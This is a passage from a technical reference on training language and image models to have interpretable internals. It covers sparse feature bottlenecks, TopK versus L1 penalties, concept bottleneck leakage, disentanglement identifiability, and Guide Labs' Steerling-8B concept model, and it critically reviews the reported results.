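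They calculate each vector from its number in the list, so they don't have to store a codebook. Each coordinate of the vector is assigned a fixed subset of the bit positions in the number's binary form. The coordinate is positive if an even number of those bits are 1, and negative otherwise. For example, 6 is 110 in binary, so in vector 6 a coordinate whose subset is the first two bits is positive, and one whose subset is only the first bit is negative. With a suitable choice of subsets, every pair of vectors is nearly perpendicular. For hidden states with 2,048 dimensions, no cosine between two vectors exceeds about 0.04 in absolute value.

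In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, a bottleneck before each feed-forward block works as follows:

1. Keep the 16 coordinates of the hidden state with the largest scores.
2. Each of these 16 features has a fixed set of more specific features below it. Score those features, and keep the 32 largest from a pool of 32,768.
3. Add up the vectors of the 48 selected features, each multiplied by its score.
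4. Scale the sum to the length of the original hidden state and pass it to the feed-forward block.

The feed-forward block receives only these 48 features. Information can also pass through the attention heads, which still read the full hidden state.

Since the vectors are fixed, training has to move the model's concepts onto them. Mack and colleagues hypothesize that almost any large set of nearly perpendicular vectors would work. In early experiments, up to 90% of the features died during training. Standardizing each feature's scores with a running mean and standard deviation eliminated dead features.

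The bottleneck makes training much slower. The 1.3-billion-parameter model needed 20 billion tokens to reach about the same loss as an ordinary model trained on 3 billion, and each token took 1.2 times as long, which implies about eight times the training time. For a 200-million-parameter model, the factor was about 14.

Mack and colleagues compared the model's built-in features with those of two kinds of sparse autoencoder trained on an ordinary model with a similar loss. The built-in features were better at identifying labeled concepts and showed almost no feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate on special cases. The researchers also needed to change fewer features to make the model give a different answer, such as "he" instead of "she". But the built-in features got lower automated interpretability scores than both kinds of autoencoder.

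The lower score counts against the hope that sparsity alone makes features easy to describe. The problem may not be very serious, because Mack and colleagues cite a finding that autoencoders trained on random, untrained transformers score almost as well as those trained on trained transformers. But Mack and colleagues also found that positive and negative values of the same feature usually stood for unrelated concepts, and they counted these as two features before testing. Most of the features would have been polysemantic if each had been counted as one.

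The steering advantage was also small in absolute terms. On a 0-to-2 scale of how strongly a target concept appeared in the text, the best average was about 0.23 with the bottleneck and 0.18 with the autoencoder. Mack and colleagues steered all layers of one model and a single layer of the other because each approach worked best that way.

These scores can't be compared directly with the Sparse Transformer's 0.866 because the two experiments used different text, model sizes and baselines. Korznikov and colleagues compared sparse neurons with ordinary neurons, which are known to be hard to describe, while Mack and colleagues compared built-in features with autoencoder features, which are trained to be sparse.

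### Hard limits and soft penalties

TopK sets a hard limit of K active neurons. A soft penalty instead adds a term to the loss, and training can reduce that term in ways the researcher didn't intend.

In a feed-forward block with ReLU, the L1 penalty can be reduced without making activity sparser. Halving every neuron's incoming weights and bias halves its activity, and doubling its outgoing weights restores the original output. The penalty falls by half, but the same neurons are active and the model's predictions don't change. Weight decay, which penalizes large weights, discourages this rescaling only partly. TopK avoids the problem because halving all the activations doesn't change which ones are largest.

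The essay *Training for Interpretability* compares hard and soft methods on a six-layer model of about 30 million parameters, also trained on TinyStories. It measures polysemanticity as the entropy of a neuron's activity across categories of context. A neuron that responds equally to animals, verbs and colors has an entropy of log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, while one that responds only to animals has an entropy of zero. One soft method adds this entropy to the training loss, and another penalizes correlation between neurons.

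| Training method | Perplexity (19.8 for ordinary training) | Change in polysemanticity |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, 10% of neurons active | 20.5 | −30% |
| Penalty on each neuron's context entropy | about 20.3 | −20% |
| L1 penalty | about 22.8 | −5% |
| Penalty on correlation between neurons | about 21.3 | +15% |

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss in nats, so lower is better. TopK did best, although about 35% of its neurons were never active on the validation text. The L1 penalty reduced the share of active neurons from about 85% to 60%. According to the essay, it mostly weakened the activations without making neurons more selective, as expected from the loophole. The correlation penalty made neurons more independent but also more polysemantic, which fits the earlier argument that independent units need not represent recognizable concepts.

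The context-entropy penalty is the closest of these methods to the subject of this reference, since it directly lowers an entropy inside a language model during training. Unlike the four quantities defined at the start, it requires someone to choose the categories. The penalty seemed to work at its weakest setting, but when it was 100 times stronger, the model's predictions became much worse and polysemanticity rose instead of falling.

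The 20% improvement is weak evidence for clearer concepts, because the penalty lowers the same kind of entropy that the evaluation measures. A neuron could reach zero entropy by responding to an arbitrary mixture of animals. As a more independent check, the essay's author rated 20 neurons from each model by looking at the examples that activated them most strongly. Nine seemed monosemantic with TopK, seven with the context-entropy penalty, five with ordinary training and four with the correlation penalty. A difference of two or four neurons in 20 could easily be due to chance.

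The essay's models also seem to predict the stories poorly. The Sparse Transformer's loss of 1.466 corresponds to a perplexity of about 4.3 if the loss is measured in nats, compared with 19.8 for the essay's ordinary model. Different ways of splitting text into tokens might explain some of this gap, but probably not all of it. A penalty could have different effects on a well-trained model.

Each method had one run per setting, with two or three settings at most. Training the same model with a different random seed could plausibly change perplexity by half a point, or change which penalty looks best. The essay presents its results as preliminary, and they are useful mainly for suggesting what to test again. The advantage of TopK is more believable than the other results because Korznikov and colleagues found a much larger effect with a much stricter limit, 0.1% of neurons instead of 10%.

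Sparse autoencoders can also supply a soft penalty. In a small experiment on the works of Shakespeare, researchers placed autoencoders before and after each block of a four-layer model and added the autoencoders' losses to the model's own. They had to divide the reconstruction error by the length of the hidden states, because the model could otherwise have lowered the error by shrinking those states. They then trained new autoencoders on the finished model. At about 50 active features, the new autoencoders did less damage to the model's predictions than autoencoders trained on an ordinary model.

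This result averages ten pairs of models, so it is less likely to be an accident of one run, although one layer still sometimes got worse. The hidden states had only 64 dimensions, and the model easily overfitted its small dataset. The penalty made the hidden states easier for an autoencoder to reconstruct, but a feature that mixes several concepts can also help with reconstruction, and nobody scored descriptions of the features.

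### Sparse attention

Most of these models leave attention unrestricted. Mack and colleagues tried placing their bottleneck before the attention heads instead of before the feed-forward blocks. The model reached a similar prediction loss, but they didn't pursue this version because its features seemed less interpretable, though they report no scores to support this.

A different approach makes the attention weights themselves sparse, so that a head concentrates its weight on a few tokens and gives the rest zero. *Is Sparse Attention More Interpretable?* (Meister, Lazov and colleagues, 2021) found little support, in three text classification tasks, for the idea that the remaining weights explain which words mattered. Attention weights apply to hidden states, and the hidden state at one position can contain information from many other words. In "the film was not good", for example, a head could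 put all its weight on "good" after an earlier layer had added the effect of "not" to that hidden state. Meister and colleagues found only a weak relationship between the input words and the hidden states at the same positions, with or without sparse attention. In their experiments, sparsity seemed if anything to make attention a less plausible explanation of what the model did.

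## Information penalties on layers with labelled concepts

In the experiments described so far, researchers usually trained a representation first and looked for concepts in it afterwards. They can instead choose the concepts in advance, label the training data with them and give each concept its own unit. An information penalty is then needed only to keep other information out of each unit. Such penalties have worked in some image models, though sometimes with a large loss of accuracy. Guide Labs, a company that has trained a large language model with labelled concepts, uses other methods.

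### Concept bottleneck models and leakage

Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck models in 2020. To build one that identifies birds, people first label the training photos with concepts such as "red wings". One part of the model computes a unit for each concept from the photo, and another part predicts the species from those units alone. Training often minimizes

task loss + β × concept loss

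where the concept loss measures how badly the units predict the labels. If the model wrongly decides that a bird has red wings, a person can correct that unit and let the model predict the species again. Researchers call this an intervention.

The units usually have continuous values, so a unit labeled with one concept can also carry other information about the input, which is called leakage. In the eight-word example, a unit labeled "animal" could have a different value for each word, from 0.6 to 0.9 for the four animals and from 0.1 to 0.4 for the four tools. A cutoff of 0.5 always gives the right label, but the exact value identifies the word, so the unit carries 3 bits instead of 1. The concept loss pushes the values toward 0 and 1, but the next layer can still use small differences between them.

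Leakage makes the label misleading and can make interventions harmful. Setting the unit to a standard value for "animal" erases the information about which animal it was, and the rest of the model may depend on that information.

### Penalizing only what the label leaves out

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that the usual training objective asks each unit to contain its concept but never asks it to contain nothing else. They add a penalty on

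I(Z_j; X | C_j)

which is the information that unit j carries about the input beyond its label C_j. For the leaky "animal" unit this is 2 bits. For a unit with one value for animals and another for tools, it is zero, so representing the concept itself costs nothing.

They penalize an upper bound on this quantity, as in other variational bottlenecks, but the reference distribution depends on the label. For a yes/no concept, the reference mean is +3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The encoder computes a mean for each image and adds noise with a standard deviation of 1. The penalty is half the squared distance between the encoder's mean and the reference mean. For example, an image with red wings and an encoder mean of 2.5 has a penalty of 0.125 nats.

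Almudévar and colleagues tested this on five image datasets: MPI3D and Shapes3D (simple objects), CIFAR-10 (small photos in ten classes), CUB (birds), and AwA2 (animals). They deliberately left some useful attributes unlabeled. To measure leakage, they trained one classifier to predict an unlabeled attribute from the concept labels, and another to predict it from both the labels and the units. Leakage is the share of the attribute's entropy that the units remove beyond what the labels remove. All values in the table are percentages.

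| Dataset | Leakage, ordinary | Leakage, strongest penalty | Task accuracy, ordinary | Task accuracy, strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 24.9 |
| Shapes3D | 18.1 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 30.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5 | 17.6 | 73.8 | 70.5 |
| CUB | 3.8 | 2.4 | 77.6 | 73.5 |
| AwA2 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 91.1 | 88.7 |

On the two datasets of simple objects, the penalty removed all the measured leakage, and accuracy fell to about what the labeled concepts alone allow. Almudévar and colleagues argue that this fall isn't a defect, because the ordinary models' accuracy came from information that their labels don't cover. That is reasonable if the aim is a faithful explanation, but explaining a model that is right a quarter of the time is of little use. On CIFAR-10, the penalty hardly reduced leakage.

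The units still represented their assigned concepts. Concept accuracy didn't change on CIFAR-10 and fell by half a percentage point on CUB and AwA2. The units also matched the labels more closely on statistical measures of similarity and separation.

The ordinary models had no noise in their units, so the comparison tests the noise and the penalty together. Noise alone probably explains little of the difference, because a model without the penalty could make its means so large that the noise had little effect. On MPI3D, leakage also fell from 10.7% to zero as the penalty grew, while the noise stayed the same.

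The leakage measure can miss information that the units carry beyond their labels. With the weakest penalty, the Shapes3D model had a leakage of 2.5%, yet it still identified the object's shape every time. Models that passed on only yes/no concepts did so 29.7% of the time. The units must therefore have contained a lot of information about shape that their labels don't account for. The measure missed it because it tested for the unlabeled colors of the floor and wall, not the shape the model had to predict.

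Almudévar and colleagues found that correcting several concepts at once sometimes raised the error of the ordinary models. On CIFAR-10 and CUB, models with a weak or medium penalty benefited most from corrections. On AwA2, where there was little leakage to begin with, all the methods did about equally well.

### Penalizing everything the units know about the image

*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi et al., 2026) penalizes I(X;Z), written there as I(X;C), where Z is all the concept units together. The penalty applies equally to information about a concept and to other information that leaks into its unit. It is 1 bit for the pure "animal" unit and 3 bits for the leaky one. The concept and task losses therefore have to preserve the information about the concept.

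One version of the method estimates I(X;Z) from samples. The other rewrites the whole objective in terms of entropies, and this version rewards higher concept entropy. The term that encourages the units to carry information about the model's internal features adds H(Z), while the penalty subtracts only β × H(Z). The net term is (1 − β) × H(Z), or 0.5 × H(Z) with the β = 0.5 used in the experiments.

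The first form of the entropy version reached 60.8% accuracy on CUB, compared with 70.8% for an ordinary model. It worked after Galliamov and colleagues stopped the entropy term from changing the image encoder. They estimate H(Z) as the sum of the logarithms of the units' standard deviations. If these describe the added noise, as the setup suggests, the term rewards noise, which could limit information.

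The table shows the results for the main model, which passes on continuous values and trains its two parts together. The datasets are CUB, AwA2 and aPY, which has 32 varied classes. The impurity score compares how well each unit predicts the other concepts with how well the true labels predict them. A score of zero is best.

| Measure | Ordinary | Estimated information | Entropy version |
|---|---|---|---|
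| Accuracy on CUB (%) | 70.8 | 72.6 | 72.7 |
| Accuracy on AwA2 (%) | 87.6 | 87.4 | 87.8 |
| Accuracy on aPY (%) | 79.7 | 86.0 | 85.0 |
| Impurity on CUB | 4.69 | 2.00 | 2.01 |
| Average accuracy during interventions, CUB (%) | 54.4 | 64.6 | 65.6 |
| Average accuracy during interventions, AwA2 (%) | 84.8 | 92.2 | 91.5 |

Here leakage fell without the loss of accuracy that Almudévar and colleagues saw. One likely reason is that these models had labels for most of the useful concepts. When Galliamov and colleagues removed the most informative half of the concepts, impurity on CUB rose to 16.3 in the ordinary model and to 13.2 in the one with the information penalty. A good set of concepts therefore prevented much more leakage than the penalty did.

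The paper's claim of consistent improvement is too strong. On AwA2, the penalized version was less accurate in 7 of 14 comparisons across seven kinds of concept bottleneck model and two penalties. Some of the leakage scores are also doubtful. Two of the ordinary models have identical scores on CUB and AwA2, including the standard deviations, which suggests a copying error.

The intervention results are also hard to interpret. Galliamov and colleagues report that the accuracy of their penalized models rises steadily as a person corrects more concepts. The average of a rising curve can't be lower than its starting point, but the averages for CUB are 64.6% and 65.6%, while the accuracy without corrections is about 73%. The intervention test may have used models trained differently.

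It is also unclear whether lower information caused the improvements. In the main model, the estimated information about the image rose when the researchers added the penalty. They suggest that the ordinary model compresses too much and discards useful features. In another kind of model, information fell as intended. Varying the penalty's weight, β, from 0.1 to 0.9 barely changed accuracy, which stayed between 72.2% and 72.9% on CUB. The penalized models also have extra layers that add noise to the concepts, and these layers could be responsible for the improvements. Training the same layers with β = 0 would have tested this.

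### Why labels may be necessary

Both papers rely on labels that specify what each unit should represent. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) showed why such labels are hard to avoid in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. They considered data produced by two or more independent continuous factors, such as the size and brightness of an object. A disentangled representation has a separate unit for each factor.

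Suppose size s and brightness b each follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define

u = (s + b)/√2 and v = (s − b)/√2

The variables u and v are also independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. For any program that draws images from s and b, another program can convert u and v back to s and b and draw the same images. Both programs produce each image equally often, so no number of images can reveal which pair is the real one. Yet a unit for u responds to both size and brightness.

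The theorem extends this to any independent continuous factors. There are infinitely many ways to mix them so that every new factor depends on every old one, yet the new factors have the same joint distribution as the old ones. A method that uses only the data therefore isn't guaranteed to find the original factors without further assumptions about the model and the data.

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 variational autoencoders on seven image datasets with known factors. The models had various extra penalties, some on the information in the code and some on the dependence between its units. The penalties mostly had their intended statistical effects. But the random seed and the strength of the penalty affected disentanglement more than the choice of method did, and the researchers found no reliable way to identify the well-disentangled models without labels. This is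 probably the broadest test of whether information penalties find the right units by themselves, though it used simple images and not language.

The theorem does not rule out other assumptions that could replace labels, such as a restricted class of models. If the data are a linear mixture of independent factors, and at most one factor is Gaussian, independent component analysis can recover the factors, apart from their order and scale. This works because the same mixing that leaves the distribution of Gaussian factors unchanged alters the distribution of other factors.

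Discrete concepts can also help, since the theorem covers only continuous factors. Suppose one concept applies to 10% of inputs and another, independent concept applies to 30%. The four combinations have frequencies of 3%, 7%, 27% and 63%. Two yes/no units can encode these combinations in many ways, but the units are independent only if each represents one of the concepts (or its opposite). Barlow's minimum-entropy code would therefore recover both concepts, which it couldn't do for the eight equally likely words. However, concepts in text are seldom independent, so this approach is less reliable than the example makes it look.

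Weak supervision takes less work than full labelling. If someone supplies pairs of images that differ only in size, the correct code changes in one unit, while the mixed code changes in both u and v. Full labels are still the most direct solution if someone can provide enough of them.

### A language model with 33,000 labeled concepts

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) presents Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that Guide Labs trained with labelled concepts from the start. It generates text by filling in blocks of masked tokens.

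The researchers used language models to label the text because labeling enough of it by hand would have been impossible. One model attached about 500 million short tags to 44 million passages. The researchers grouped and filtered the tags into more than 33,000 concepts, which a second model used to label the training text. The quality checks were lenient. A label passed with a score of 2 out of 5, which meant the concept was at least minimally present in the passage.

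The concepts enter the model between its last hidden state h and the output layer, which receives

known part + unknown part + residual

The known part is a sum of vectors, one for each labeled concept, each multiplied by an activation between 0 and 1. The unknown part has the same form but uses a much larger set of unlabeled vectors. For each token, the model keeps only the highest-scoring unknown concepts, so they resemble the features of a top-k autoencoder. The residual is what remains of h after subtracting the other two parts.

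Because the output layer is linear, each concept's contribution to the score of every possible token can be computed exactly. This is an advantage over a sparse autoencoder, whose reconstruction only approximates the hidden state. But the three parts add up to h, so the decomposition doesn't limit the information available to the output layer. Training randomly removes some of the residual to discourage the model from relying on it.

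Training minimizes a weighted sum of four losses:

1. The language-modeling loss measures how well the model predicts masked tokens.
2. The concept loss measures how well the known activations predict a passage's labels.
3. The reconstruction loss measures how far the unknown part is from h minus the correct known part.
4. The independence loss measures the covariance between the known and unknown parts.

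None of these penalizes entropy or the information the representation carries about the input. The reconstruction loss does the opposite, because it trains the unknown concepts to keep everything the labels leave out. The independence loss detects only linear dependence, and it changes only the unknown concepts, so it can't remove extra information that leaks into a known concept. It also depends on scale, so halving the values of the unknown concepts reduces the loss to a quarter.

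The main protection against leakage is teacher forcing. On some training steps, the model replaces its predicted known part with one computed from the labels. That version contains only information from the labels, so the output layer can't learn to depend on extra information on those steps. The company starts by doing this at every step and then does it less often, which could let leakage return.

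The labels also leave the activations considerable freedom, because they apply to whole passages and not to single tokens. The model computes the probability that a concept appears somewhere in a passage as

1 − product over tokens of (1 − activation)

With 100 masked tokens and an activation of 0.05 on each, this is 0.994. A concept that is weakly active everywhere can therefore satisfy the loss as well as one that is active on the right word. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that computing a unit's contribution exactly doesn't guarantee that its label is correct. In their example, a unit labeled "sports" also carries information about gender. The model would still compute the unit's contribution correctly, but the label would describe only part of the information the unit carries.

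### What the company's measures test

Guide Labs reports that four measures of interpretability improve as models get larger. Two of them are the concept loss and the independence loss on new text, and larger models usually do better on what they were trained to do. The third is the share of a token's score that comes from concepts:

(|known| + |unknown|) / (|known| + |unknown| + |residual|)

This measure combines labeled (known) and unlabeled (unknown) concepts. If the known concepts contribute 0.5 to a score, the unknown concepts 8 and the residual 1.5, the measure is 85%, although the known concepts account for only 5%.

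The fourth measure checks whether a known concept's vector raises the scores of related words. A language model rates how well those words match the concept's label, from 1 to 5. This is the most informative of the four measures because no loss trains it directly. But it applies only to known concepts, and it tests a concept's effect on the output, not what activates the concept. None of the four measures tests known concepts for leakage or tests whether a person could understand an unknown one. Nothing in the training objective gives the unknown concepts a meaning, so they are as hard to interpret as any unlabeled feature.

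The company trained ordinary and concept-based models across a thousandfold range of computation and reported that the concepts reduced performance slightly, by an amount that didn't grow with model size. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. This suggests that the model didn't collapse, but it doesn't show that limiting information has little effect on performance, since the unknown part and the residual are there to preserve what the labels miss.

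To make the model write about a concept, Madsen and colleagues add the concept's vector to the hidden states at several layers before the output. Later layers can transform that vector, so the exact decomposition at the end doesn't predict the full effect. To suppress a concept, they also lower the scores of the tokens that its vector makes more likely. This may remove the concept's typical words while leaving the idea in the text.

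The conditional penalty of Almudévar and colleagues could in principle limit leakage in the known concepts, but it needs a label for every activation it constrains. With one label per passage, it would pull a concept's activation toward the same value on every token, including tokens unrelated to the concept. Applying the penalty to a model like Steerling-8B would probably require labels for individual tokens.
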